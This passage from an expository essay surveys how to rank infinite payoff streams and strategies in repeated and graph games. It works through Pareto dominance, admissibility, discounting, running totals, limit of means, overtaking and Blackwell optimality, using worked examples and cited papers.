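| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

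Column 2 gives the column player 2 against either row, while column 3 gives 2 against row 1 and 0 against row 2, so the column player dismisses column 3. Comparing only the sets of possible payoffs would not allow this, because {2} does not rank above {0, 2}.

This comparison makes it harder to prove that some strategy passes the test in every round. If the row player later dropped row 2, columns 2 and 3 would tie, and the reason for dropping column 3 would disappear. To prove it, Le Roux starts with the smallest set of opponents' moves and picks a strategy that is undominated against it. Among the strategies with exactly the same results against that set, Le Roux then picks one that is undominated against the next larger set, and so on. The final choice is undominated against all of the sets, so the rounds cannot eliminate every strategy.

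### Dominance between whole strategies

*Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) compares complete strategies, including those that depend on the history of play. It assigns each infinite play a single payoff, such as the long-run average. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every combination of the other players' strategies and better against at least one. Undominated strategies are called "admissible". This definition of dominance has the same form as Pareto dominance between streams, with combinations of the opponents' strategies in place of stages.

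Players can remove dominated strategies in rounds, much as they drop moves in Le Roux's procedure. In a game that Brenguier and colleagues describe, player 1 can guarantee a long-run average of only 1 against a hostile opponent. But player 2 can secure an average of 2 by avoiding one arc, and risks getting 0 by taking it. Once player 2 removes the strategies that take this arc, player 1 can guarantee 2 as well.

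Dietmar Berwanger extended this idea to infinite games on graphs in 2007, for games in which each player simply wins or loses. Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas (2013), in *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*, build on his results. They show that dropping single moves is enough when each player's goal is to avoid certain bad nodes. A player's position has one of three values:

- 1 if the player can win whatever the others do;
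- 0 if the player can win only with the others' help;
- −1 if the player cannot win at all.

A player drops any move that leads to a position with a lower value. Repeating this in rounds leaves exactly the strategies that survive repeated removal of dominated strategies, provided that each node records which players have already lost.

With more than two payoffs, checking one node at a time may not reveal every dominated strategy. Brenguier and colleagues give an example in which a player can take a path that pays at least 5 or enter a riskier part of the graph. There, the player later chooses between a careful continuation, which guarantees at least 3 but never pays more than 5, and a bold one, which might pay 2 or 9. The careful continuation is undominated for a player already in the riskier part. But a strategy that enters the riskier part and then plays carefully is dominated from the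 start of the game, because staying out pays at least 5. An undominated strategy that enters must therefore choose the bold continuation.

### Dominated by something, but by nothing undominated

In the win-or-lose games that Berwanger studied, every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated strategy. A player who discards a dominated strategy can therefore replace it with an undominated one that does at least as well in every case. Basset, Jecker and colleagues show in *Beyond admissibility* (2018) that this can fail with only three possible payoffs.

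In the "Help-me?" game, a player can take a payoff of 1 or ask another player for help. The other player either helps, which ends the game with a payoff of 2, or sends the first player back to choose again. A player who asks forever without getting help receives 0.

| Strategy | Help comes at the first request | At the second | At the third | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settle at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
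| Ask once, then settle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask twice, then settle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask forever | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Asking once before settling dominates settling at once, asking twice dominates asking once, and so on, so every strategy that eventually settles is dominated. Asking forever is undominated, since it is the only strategy that gets 2 however late the help comes. But it dominates none of the others, because if help never comes, it pays 0 and they all pay 1. If settling also paid 0, asking forever would dominate all of them.

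A player who discards every dominated strategy is left with the only one that risks getting nothing. I would not call that cautious, and it is hard to see why asking a hundred times and then settling should count as irrational. *Beyond Winning Strategies* makes

 a similar point about games in which a player must reach a target within an energy budget: undominated strategies can be too optimistic, and a strategy that is certain to reach the target can be dominated. That 2024 paper therefore combines the two requirements in what it calls an "admissible winning strategy".

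Basset and colleagues instead treat a whole chain of ever-better strategies as a single option. One chain ranks at least as high as another if, for every strategy in the second, the first contains one that does at least as well in every case. The "Help-me?" game then has two undominated options: asking forever, and the chain of all strategies that ask finitely many times and then settle. The chain amounts to advice to ask many times but not forever, with no specific number given.

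Even this doesn't always work. If the other player can first wait any number of turns before the requests begin, the first player can make the number of requests depend on the length of the wait. Basset and colleagues prove that this version has chains with no undominated chain above them. This can't happen if the players have only countably many strategies, meaning that the strategies can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. That is the case, for example, if each strategy must be one that a finite automaton can carry out.

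Some games have no undominated strategy. In one example from Brenguier and colleagues, a player circles through a node as often as desired and then leaves. The payoff is the number of visits, or 0 if the player never leaves, so one more visit is always better. Brenguier and colleagues prove that undominated strategies exist if, after every history, the player can achieve both the highest payoff that the player can guarantee and the highest possible with the others' help, rather than only get close to them. Games on finite graphs with long-run average payoffs meet this condition, and so does the "Help-me?" game.

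Infinite sets of strategies also complicate removal in rounds, because some strategies may still be removable after infinitely many rounds. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, allow removal to continue past that point in games where every play ends but there may be no limit on its length. *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* defines a form of removal that gives the same result in any order, even with infinitely many strategies. However, the same paper shows that removal can create a false Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium only of the reduced game. This can happen when all of a player's profitable deviations have already been removed.

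Le Roux's procedure avoids these problems because it uses only stationary plans, of which a finite graph has finitely many, and still compares the remaining moves with those already dropped. In the "Help-me?" game, suppose the player gets 1 per stage after settling, 2 per stage after receiving help, and 0 until then. Settling gives {1} at every stage, while asking gives {0} at stage 1 and {0, 2} afterwards. Neither sequence beats the other, so the player keeps both moves. But the procedure excludes asking three times and then settling, because that plan involves different choices at the same node.

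## What does discounting add?

Discounting ranks streams that dominance leaves unranked, by giving each stage a weight. The payoff at stage 1 counts in full. The player multiplies the payoff at stage 2 by a number d between 0 and 1, the payoff at stage 3 by d², and so on. The discounted sum of a stream x is

x₁ + d·x₂ + d²·x₃ + d³·x₄ + …

The number d is the discount factor, and a lower d means a less patient player. If payoffs stay between fixed limits, the discounted sum is always finite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes this as one of the standard reasons for discounting.

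The discount factor d can have several meanings. If money earns interest at rate r per stage, then d = 1/(1 + r), because that much money now grows to 1 by the next stage. d can also be the probability that the game continues for another stage. The discounted sum is then the player's expected total payoff, and the game lasts 1/(1 − d) stages on average. Or d may describe how much a player prefers to receive payoffs sooner.

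Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − d gives its normalised form, which is a weighted average because the weights add to 1. A constant stream of 1s is therefore worth 1 whatever d is. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, calls the normalised form the standard criterion for discounted streams, and notes that it approaches the long-run average, if that average exists, as d approaches 1.

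### One number for each stream

The normalised sums of the four test streams are:

- A = 1, 1, 1, 1, … is worth 1.
- B = 3, 0, 3, 0, … is worth 3/(1 + d).
- C = 0, 2, 2, 2, … is worth 2d.
- D = 0, 0, 0, 0, … is worth 0.

Before normalising, B sums to 3(1 + d² + d⁴ + …) = 3/(1 − d²), and multiplying by 1 − d gives 3/(1 + d). C is a constant stream of 2s that starts one stage late.

| Discount factor | A | B | C |
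| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.73 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.98 |

B is worth more than C when 3/(1 + d) > 2d, or equivalently 2d² + 2d < 3. This holds when d is below (√7 − 1)/2, or about 0.823, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 21.5 percent per stage. When d is above that value, C is worth more.

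A player choosing among the three never picks A, because B is worth more than 1.5 for every d. We could not rule out A by dominance, but we can by discounting, even without knowing d. We still need to know d to choose between B and C.

### Dominance as agreement

Suppose many evaluators each rate a stream by a weighted sum of its payoffs, using nonnegative stage weights with a finite total. Discounters do this, as does someone who cares only about stage 7. If payoffs are bounded, all these sums are finite.

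Suppose each evaluator rates a payoff stream by a weighted sum of its stage payoffs, with non-negative weights. Then every evaluator rates stream y at least as high as stream x if and only if y's payoff is at least as high as x's at every stage. Non-negative weights cannot make y's sum lower if its payoff is never lower, and an evaluator who cares only about a stage where y's payoff is lower rates y below x.

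The two versions of dominance correspond to slightly different groups of evaluators:

- y strictly dominates x exactly when everyone who gives weight to at least one stage rates y higher.
- y Pareto-dominates x exactly when everyone who gives some weight to every stage rates y higher.

In *Ranking investment projects*, Foster and Mitra (2003) prove the Pareto version for streams of finite length. An evaluator can put almost all the weight on a single stage, so one lower payoff is enough to prevent agreement. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) similarly shows that one source of information is more valuable than another under every possible weighting of dates only if it is at least as informative at each date.

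Every discounter therefore respects both versions of dominance, but discounters can violate eventual dominance. For example, C eventually dominates A, but a player with d below 1/2 prefers A.

### Running totals

Agreement is easier to reach if we exclude evaluators who weight a later stage more than an earlier one. It then depends on each stream's running total, the sum of its payoffs so far.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
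| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

If y's running total is never behind x's, every evaluator whose weights never rise rates y at least as high. The proof uses summation by parts. Let zₖ = yₖ − xₖ be y's lead at stage k, and let Zₖ = z₁ + … + zₖ be its lead in the running totals. Replacing each zₖ with Zₖ − Zₖ₋₁ and collecting terms gives

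w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ = (w₁ − w₂)Z₁ + (w₂ − w₃)Z₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Zₙ₋₁ + wₙZₙ.

The weights never rise, so each weight minus the next is at least zero. Each Zₖ is also at least zero, because y's running total is never behind x's. So the weighted sum of y's leads is at least zero however many stages we include, and y's full weighted sum can't be lower than x's.

The converse also holds. An evaluator who gives weight 1 to each of the first n stages and 0 to the rest compares the running totals at stage n, and so weakly prefers y only if y's total is not behind at that stage. A discounter's weights fall at every stage, so if y's running total is never behind and is ahead at least once, every discounter strictly prefers y.

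No discounter picks A because B's running total is always ahead of A's. Two changes that every discounter welcomes also turn A into B: moving the 1 from each even stage to the stage before it, which gives 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and then adding 1 at every odd stage.

The running totals of B and C cross. B is ahead for the first three stages, they tie at stage 4, and C first takes the lead at stage 6. The totals of A and C cross too, so running totals rank neither pair.

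### Ranking streams without fixing the rate

Running totals came into finance because a firm may know what two projects would pay without knowing which interest rate to use. Bøhren and Hansen (1980), in *Capital budgeting with unspecified discount rates*, and Ekern (1981), in *Time Dominance Efficiency Analysis*, studied "time dominance", which ranks one project above another if the first is worth more under every discounting rule in some class. When the class contains all rules whose weights fall over time, the test is to compare the projects' running totals.

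Restricting the weights to a narrower class lets us rank more pairs of streams. For example, the running total of 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … is ahead of that of 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, … at stage 1 but behind at stage 2, so comparing running totals doesn't rank the two streams. Now suppose each drop in the weights is no larger than the drop before it, as with a constant discount factor. Summing by parts a second time shows that we can then compare running totals of the running totals. These are 1, 2, 4, 6, … for the first stream and 0, 2, 4, 6, … for the second, so the first stream ranks higher.

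In their main analysis, Foster and Mitra assume that the interest rate stays the same over time, and require the ranking of two projects by present value to hold at every such rate. In their example, project a costs $10 million and pays $5 million after one year and $8 million after two. Project b costs $12 million and pays $10 million and then $3 million. At 5 percent, a is worth about $2 million and b about $250,000. If d is the present value of a dollar paid in one year, a is worth 2 − 5d + 5d² million dollars more than b. This is positive for every d, even though b has the higher running total after one year.

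To test for agreement, they rewrite the lead in terms of d and 1 − d:

2(1 − d)² − d(1 − d) + 2d².

If no coefficient were negative, the lead would have to be positive for every d between 0 and 1. Here the middle coefficient is −1, so the test doesn't settle the matter. Multiplying by (1 − d) + d, which equals 1, changes the form but not the value:

2(1 − d)³ + d(1 − d)² + d²(1 − d) + 2d³.

Now no coefficient is negative, so a is better at every rate. Using Sergei Bernstein's 1915 result, Foster and Mitra prove that repeating this step always reveals agreement if it exists, though it can take many repetitions. For example, a lead of 1 − 6d + 10d² + d³ is positive at every rate, but the test takes 16 multiplications to show it.

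A very patient player and a very impatient one can prefer the same stream while a player in between prefers the other, so checking only the two extremes isn't enough. With discount factor d, the stream 4, 0, 10, 0, 0, … is worth 4 − 13d + 10d² more than 0, 13, 0, 0, 0, …. This difference is positive when d is 0.4 or 0.9 and negative when d is 0.6, so the ranking switches twice as d rises. Economists met similar double switches in a debate about capital theory in the 1960s.

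Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, study how to choose when there are several plausible discount factors. Suppose one adviser recommends 0.8 and another 0.95. The first values B at 1.67 and C at 1.60, while the second values B at 1.54 and C at 1.90. If we require unanimity, B and C stay unranked. A utilitarian rule averages the advisers' values, which gives 1.60 for B and 1.75 for C. A maxmin rule uses each stream's lowest value, which is 1.54 for B and 1.60 for C. Both rules rank C higher here, but they would rank B higher if the advisers recommended 0.5 and 0.9, so we still need to decide whose discount factors to include.

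In a 2016 working paper of the same title, Chambers and Echenique also describe everything that all discount factors agree on, for endless streams whose payoffs have a finite total even when we ignore their signs. If every discounter rates y at least as high as x, we can get from x as close as we like to y by combining changes such as these:

- adding to the payoff at some stage;
- moving some payoff one stage earlier;
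- taking 2 units from one stage and giving 1 to each of its neighbours.

The last change turns 0, 2, 0, … into 1, 0, 1, …, and its value is positive because it equals 1 − 2d + d² = (1 − d)². The other changes come from higher powers of 1 − d and have no simple economic interpretation. The result appeared in the journal article *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (2020), which compares it to the way all risk-averse people dislike a gamble that adds spread without raising the average.

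Averaging over discount factors can make a player's preferences reverse as time passes. If 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, stage 2 gets 0.7 times the weight of stage 1, but stage 11 gets about 0.9 times the weight of stage 10. The effective discount rate falls over time towards the lowest plausible rate, as *Evaluating the Infinite* explains for an uncertain risk of extinction. A player with these weights prefers 10 at stage 1 to 13 at stage 2, but prefers 13 at stage 11 to 10 at stage 10. If the player restarts the weights from stage 10 when it arrives, they will take the 10.

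With a constant discount factor d, adding the same n stages to the start of two streams doesn't change their ranking, because it multiplies the gap between their discounted sums by dⁿ. This is convenient in a sequential game, where players compare the same continuations from different nodes, but the constant factor is an extra assumption. *Financial Measurement of Capital Investments* derives discounting from conditions on how an investor ranks cash flows, but allows a different interest rate in each period until it adds a condition called "temporal consistency".

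Two later papers extend this work. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) studies a cautious rule that penalizes each discount factor according to how implausible it seems. If the decision maker follows the experts whenever they are unanimous, every discount factor that no expert recommends gets an infinite penalty and is ruled out.

*Comparative Patience* (2024) compares people rather than streams, using the drops between successive weights that appear in summation by parts. If Alice and Bob both give stage 1 a weight of 1, Alice is more patient than Bob when none of her drops is larger than his at the same step. Two people with different constant discount factors never meet this condition over an infinite horizon. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, the first four drops are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.073. With d = 0.5, they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.063, so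 the person with the lower discount factor has the smaller drop at the fourth step.

### The extremely impatient player

The lexicographic order ranks two streams by their payoffs at the first stage where they differ. It ranks B first, then A, then C, because they pay 3, 1 and 0 at stage 1. C and D tie at stage 1, and C ranks higher because it pays more at stage 2. This order ranks every pair of different numerical streams.

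Le Roux shows that the lexicographic order agrees with Pareto dominance whenever Pareto dominance ranks two streams. If y Pareto-dominates x, then y has the higher payoff at the first stage where they differ. The order also agrees with running-total dominance for the same reason.

For any two streams with bounded payoffs, a discounter agrees with the lexicographic order once d is low enough. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, a single threshold works for all pairs. Suppose y and x first differ at stage m, where y pays more. Its lead there is at least 1, and it can lose at most M at each later stage. The lead in discounted sums is therefore at least

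dᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − M(d + d² + d³ + …)) = dᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − Md/(1 − d)),

which is positive when d < 1/(M + 1). The test streams have payoffs from 0 to 3, so discounting must agree with the lexicographic order when d is below 1/4. That is a very impatient player, with an interest rate above 300 percent per stage. These particular four streams keep their lexicographic order until d reaches 1/2, where C catches up with A.

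Ordinary decimals show why the threshold is 1/(M + 1). *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) treats a discounted sum as a number written in base 1/d. When d = 1/10, the stream 3, 0, 3, 0, … becomes 3.0303…, and comparing streams of digits is like comparing decimals. Here M is 9, so d is exactly at the threshold, and 1, 0, 0, 0, … ties with 0, 9, 9, 9, … because 0.999… equals 1. If payoffs can be larger than 9, the stream with the larger first payoff can even be worth less. For example, 1, 0, 0, 0, … is worth 1, but 0, 11, 0, 0, … is worth 1.1.

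If payoffs can be any real numbers, no discount factor d works for every pair of streams. However low d is, a large enough payoff at stage 2 outweighs a small one at stage 1.

### The price of a complete ranking

With a discount factor, a player can rank any two streams with bounded payoffs or judge them tied. But dominance doesn't determine the discount factor, and economists disagree about what it should be. Chambers and Echenique cite a survey in which Martin Weitzman asked over 2,000 economists what annual rate they would use for long-term projects. The average answer was 3.96 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. They also cite a dispute over climate policy in which Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 percent and William Nordhaus preferred 3 percent. A benefit a century away keeps about 90 percent of its value at Stern's rate and about 5 percent at Nordhaus's.

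Foster and Mitra recommend reporting the range of rates for which a conclusion holds. For B and C, that means saying that B is better when d is below 0.823 and C is better when d is above it. If everyone agrees that d is at least 0.9, C is better whatever the exact value.

The other drawback is that distant stages count for almost nothing. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) uses the fact that the influence of later payoffs shrinks exponentially, so finitely many stages always show which of two unequal discounted sums is larger. When d = 0.5 and payoffs lie between 0 and 3, B's normalised lead over C is 1 after two stages, and later payoffs can change it by at most 0.75. B's sum would therefore be larger even if its later payoffs were all 0 and C's were all 3. When d = 0.9, the first 26 stages show that C's sum is larger. However, no finite number of stages can prove that two sums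 are equal.

Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2018) prove in *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* that a finite automaton reading two streams of bounded whole-number payoffs side by side can compare their discounted sums only if 1/d is a whole number. The automaton has to store the lead so far, scaled up by 1/d at each stage to make it comparable with the payoffs still to come. If 1/d is a whole number, so is the scaled lead, and only finitely many values leave the result open. Otherwise the lead can take too many fractional values for a finite memory to store. This difficulty does not arise for stationary strategies on a finite graph, since their streams repeat and a formula gives each discounted sum.

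With d = 0.9, a payoff at stage 100 has about 1/34,000 of the weight of a payoff at stage 1. The player would accept a loss of 33,000 at stage 100 in return for a gain of 1 now. If the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each stage, this trade makes sense as a bet, because only about one game in 34,000 lasts that long. If the player is sure the game will continue, the trade reflects only a preference for earlier payoffs, which is hard to defend at this scale. Raising d moves the problem to later stages but doesn't remove it. With d = 0.99, a payoff at stage 1,000 still has less than 1/20,000 of the weight of a payoff at stage 1.

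## How do long-run orderings rank streams?

A player who doesn't want to discount distant stages can weight all stages equally and compare averages or running totals as the game goes on. A player can also compare only certain payoffs, such as the lowest. These rules rank many pairs that dominance leaves unranked, but they often produce different rankings. Each of the test streams A = 1, 1, 1, …, B = 3, 0, 3, 0, … and C = 0, 2, 2, 2, … comes first under at least one of these rules.

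### Averages and running totals

The limit of means ranks streams by their long-run average payoff per stage. A's long-run average is 1 and B's is 1.5. C's average after n stages is 2 − 2/n, which approaches 2, so C ranks first, then B, then A. If a stream eventually repeats a cycle, its long-run average is the average over that cycle.

The average payoff of some streams never converges. Marinacci gives the example 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, …, in which each block of equal payoffs is twice as long as the one before. The average falls to 1/3 by the end of each block of 0s and rises to about 2/3 by the end of each later block of 1s. If each block is N times as long as the last, the average moves between about 1/(N + 1) and N/(N + 1), which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 when N is large.

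The usual remedy is to rank such a stream by the lower limit of its average, the lowest level that the average keeps returning to or approaching. Another version compares two streams directly, ranking y above x if y's average lead over x eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. The two versions agree if both averages settle, but may differ otherwise. For example, the lower limit ranks a constant stream of 1/2s above Marinacci's stream, whose lower limit is 1/3. The direct comparison leaves them unranked because the constant stream's average lead keeps changing sign.

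Overtaking compares running totals without dividing by the number of stages. Stream y overtakes stream x if, from some stage on, y's running total is always ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. C's running total compares with B's as follows:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C's lead over B | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

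From stage 8 on, C is ahead of B by at least 1, so C overtakes B. Both C and B overtake A, so overtaking gives the same ranking as averages. The two rankings agree whenever two streams have different long-run averages, because the running total of the stream with the higher average pulls ahead without limit.

Catching up, a weaker rule, counts y as at least as good as x if y's running total is never behind x's from some stage on. It ranks y strictly higher if x is not also at least as good as y. Compare 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … with the same stream delayed by one stage, 0, 1/2, 1/4, …. The first stream's running total is always ahead, so catching up ranks it higher. Overtaking requires a fixed margin, and it ranks neither stream above the other because the lead halves at every stage.

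The names vary between authors. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, uses "catching up" in the sense used here. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, call this rule "overtaking" and use "catching up" for a version that also allows y to be behind by an amount that shrinks to zero. Under that version, the two streams above tie.

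### The lowest payoffs and the payoffs that recur

Three other rules don't add payoffs at all:

- The worst-payoff rule compares the lowest payoff anywhere in each stream.
- The lower limit of payoffs is the lowest level that a stream's payoffs keep returning to or approaching. Unlike the worst payoff, it isn't affected by a bad start.
- Le Roux proposes an order based on the payoffs that occur infinitely often. It compares the highest of these in each stream and, if they are equal, the lowest.

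The test streams compare as follows:

| Ordering | A | B | C | First choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of means | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | C |
| Overtaking | overtakes neither | overtakes A | overtakes A and B | C |
| Lower limit of payoffs | 1 | 0 | 2 | C |
| Worst payoff | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Recurring payoffs | 1 | 3 and 0 | 2 | B |

No player who discounts future payoffs picks A, but a player who cares about the worst payoff does. Ruling out A therefore depends on letting gains at some stages make up for losses at others.

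Le Roux's order does not depend on how frequently each payoff recurs. A stream that gives 5 once every million stages and 0 otherwise ranks above one that gives 4 forever. This makes sense if the player wants to reach some target again and again, however long it takes between visits, but it is hard to defend if the payoffs are money.

Le Roux also gives a stricter version, which ranks one set of recurring payoffs above another only if none of its payoffs is lower than any payoff in the other set, and at least one is higher than some payoff there. C still ranks above A, but B is unranked against both because one of its recurring payoffs, 3, is higher than theirs and the other, 0, is lower.

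The limit of means, the lower limit and Le Roux's order are prefix-independent, so the finite starts of two streams never affect how they compare, even if those starts differ. A player using one of these rules mid-game can ignore earlier payoffs, but would also accept any finite number of bad stages in return for a slightly better long run. Overtaking ignores a start only when both streams share it.

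### Three pairs that separate the rules

Three pairs of streams, standard in the study of repeated games, bring out the differences. D is again the stream 0, 0, 0, ….

In the first pair, the player can take 1 now and lose 1 at the next stage, or get nothing. In the second, the player can give up 1 now to get 2 at the next stage. In the third, the player can wait M stages for a permanent payoff of 1, or take a single payoff of 1 immediately.

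| Ordering | 1, −1, 0, 0, … or D | −1, 2, 0, 0, … or D | M zeros, then 1s forever, or 1, 0, 0, … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting | first | first if d > 1/2 | second if M is large enough |
| Limit of means | tie | tie | first |
| Overtaking | tie | first | first |
| Lower limit of payoffs | tie | tie | first |
| Worst payoff | D | D | tie |
| Recurring payoffs | tie | tie | first |

Discounting and overtaking rank the first pair differently. A discounter values the first stream at 1 − d, which is always positive, but the stream's running total is 0 from stage 2 on. Overtaking and the limit of means rank the second pair differently, because a permanent lead of 1 in the running total does not change the long-run average.

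In the third pair, the length of the wait matters only to a discounter, who prefers the immediate payoff if the wait is at least 22 stages with d = 0.9, or at least 459 stages with d = 0.99. A player who uses overtaking or the limit of means would wait even a billion stages. People sometimes accept great losses for a lasting gain, as in a struggle for national independence, so such patience may be less absurd than it sounds.

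### Do these orderings respect dominance?

If payoffs can take only finitely many values, as they must on a finite graph, all these orderings rank y above x whenever y strictly dominates x. At every stage, y's payoff exceeds x's by at least the smallest gap between two payoff values, so y's average is higher by at least that gap and its lead in running total grows without limit. At a stage where y's payoff is lowest, x pays even less, so x has the lower worst payoff. Similar reasoning works for the lower limit and the recurring payoffs.

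Some of the rules can rank two streams equally even when one Pareto-dominates the other. The stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … Pareto-dominates D, but both have the same long-run average, lower limit, worst payoff and recurring payoffs. A player who maximizes the long-run average could therefore turn down an extra payoff of 1. Overtaking always ranks the dominating stream strictly higher. If y Pareto-dominates x, the difference between y's running total and x's never shrinks, and it becomes positive in the first period where y's payoff is higher.

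If payoffs can take infinitely many values, ties can occur even under strict dominance. The stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, … strictly dominates D, but its average is about 0.0075 after 1,000 stages and approaches 0. Both streams also have a lower limit of 0, and the first stream's payoffs get arbitrarily close to 0, so the worst-payoff rule ties too. Le Roux's order doesn't apply because no payoff in the first stream recurs, but the first stream still overtakes D.

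Nakamura therefore asks for less than the usual Pareto conditions. His "uniform Pareto" condition requires only that y rank above x when y's payoff exceeds x's at every stage by at least some fixed positive amount. The limit of means meets this condition.

Most of the rules never reverse dominance, but Le Roux's order can do so if there are infinitely many payoff values. Consider these two streams:

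- x = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- y = 1/2, 3/2, 1/2, 5/4, 1/2, 7/6, …

At each even stage k, y gives 1 + 1/k, so it strictly dominates x. But none of those payoffs recurs, so the only recurring payoff in y is 1/2. Since 1 recurs in x, Le Roux's order ranks x above y. This reversal can't happen on a finite graph.

| Ordering | Strict dominance, finitely many values | Pareto dominance, finitely many values | Strict dominance, any bounded payoffs |
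| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking, catching up | agree | agree | agree |
| Limit of means, lower limit, worst payoff | agree | can tie | can tie |
| Recurring payoffs | agrees | can tie | can tie, not apply or reverse |

Eventual dominance is a harder test. The worst-payoff rule fails it by ranking A above C. Overtaking can also rank the eventually dominant stream lower if that stream's later gains shrink quickly. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, compare 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, … with 0, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, …. The second stream pays more at every stage from stage 2 on, but these gains add up to only 1/2, less than the loss of 1 at stage 1, so the first stream overtakes the second.

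### Finer comparisons for patient players

The limit of means gives the same value to getting 1 forever and getting 1 forever after a million 0s. This is a particular problem in a Markov decision process, a model in which a single player chooses actions and chance may affect where they lead. Many plans can have the same best long-run average but do much better or worse along the way.

Overtaking can separate many of these plans, but it doesn't rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The first stream's lead in total payoff alternates between 1 and 0, so it never stays above a fixed positive amount. Average overtaking uses the average of this lead over time, which approaches 1/2, so it ranks the first stream higher. In general, it ranks y above x if y's average lead over x eventually stays above some fixed positive amount.

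Jonsson and Voorneveld start from discounting instead. They take y's discounted sum minus x's and let d approach 1. Stream y is at least as good as x if the lower limit of this difference is not negative. For the same two streams, the difference is

1 − d + d² − d³ + … = 1/(1 + d),

which also approaches 1/2. To see why the two methods agree, let Lₙ be the average of the first n leads in the running total. Summing by parts twice turns the difference in discounted sums into

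(1 − d)² × (L₁ + 2d·L₂ + 3d²·L₃ + …).

This is a weighted average of the Lₙ, since the weights add up to 1. As d approaches 1, the weight shifts to later stages, so if Lₙ converges, the difference in discounted sums approaches the same limit.

Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's "compensation principle", a player should accept a one-stage delay of a whole stream in return for the stream's long-run average, paid at the new first stage. Suppose a payoff of c is fair compensation for delaying a, b, a, b, … by one stage. Delaying it twice gives c, c, a, b, a, b, …, which must then be as good as the original. These streams differ only in their first two stages, so 2c = a + b. The fair compensation for delaying B by one stage is therefore 1.5.

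Pareto dominance, the compensation principle and additivity together fully determine the ranking of two streams whenever their stage-by-stage difference has a finite total or ends in a repeating cycle. Additivity means that adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking. The result covers every pair of streams that stationary strategies produce on a finite graph.

According to the forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, Adam Jonsson later showed that this method can also compare any two streams generated by stationary plans in a finite Markov decision process.

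The method still leaves some less regular streams unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld discuss a stream that pays 0 from stage k! (1 × 2 × … × k) to just before stage 2·k!, for every whole number k, and 1 at all other stages. The lower limit of its average is 1/2, but the lower limit of its normalised discounted sum is 3/4. The upper limit is 1 in both cases. If the player could delay this stream by one stage in return for a payoff between 3/4 and 1, their method wouldn't rank the two options.

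David Blackwell introduced an even finer standard, Blackwell optimality, in 1962. A plan is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it maximizes the discounted sum for every d between that threshold and 1. Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process has a stationary plan with this property.

We can compare two streams in the same way, ranking y above x if y has the higher discounted sum for every d close enough to 1. C then ranks above B, because its sum is higher for every d above about 0.823. The stream 1, −1, 0, 0, … ranks above D, because 1 − d is positive for every d below 1. Average overtaking and Jonsson and Voorneveld's method both give a tie between these two streams, because 1 − d approaches zero as d approaches 1.

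For streams that end in repeating cycles, this comparison ranks every pair of different streams. If p is a common multiple of the cycle lengths, multiplying the difference in discounted sums by 1 − dᵖ gives a polynomial in d. Because the streams differ, the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, so it has finitely many roots. When d is between the largest root below 1 and 1 itself, the same stream always has the larger discounted sum. This ranking agrees with Pareto dominance, and with the limit of means whenever the long-run averages differ.

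However, the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose one stream pays 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another pays 1 in every period after a delay. If the delay is long enough, the second stream is better only for discount factors above 0.999, or above any other chosen number below 1. A Blackwell-optimal plan can therefore be a poor choice for a very patient player whose discount factor is still below the threshold.

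### Why use the average?

For finitely many stages, it is natural to define complete patience as indifference to the order of payoffs. Marinacci shows that applying this definition to endless streams, together with some other conditions, leads to the lower limit of payoffs rather than the average. But reordering infinitely many stages can change how often each payoff occurs. For example, we can rearrange a stream that pays 1 at every second stage and 0 otherwise so that it pays 1 only at every fourth stage. A player who ignores order completely must treat both streams as equally good.

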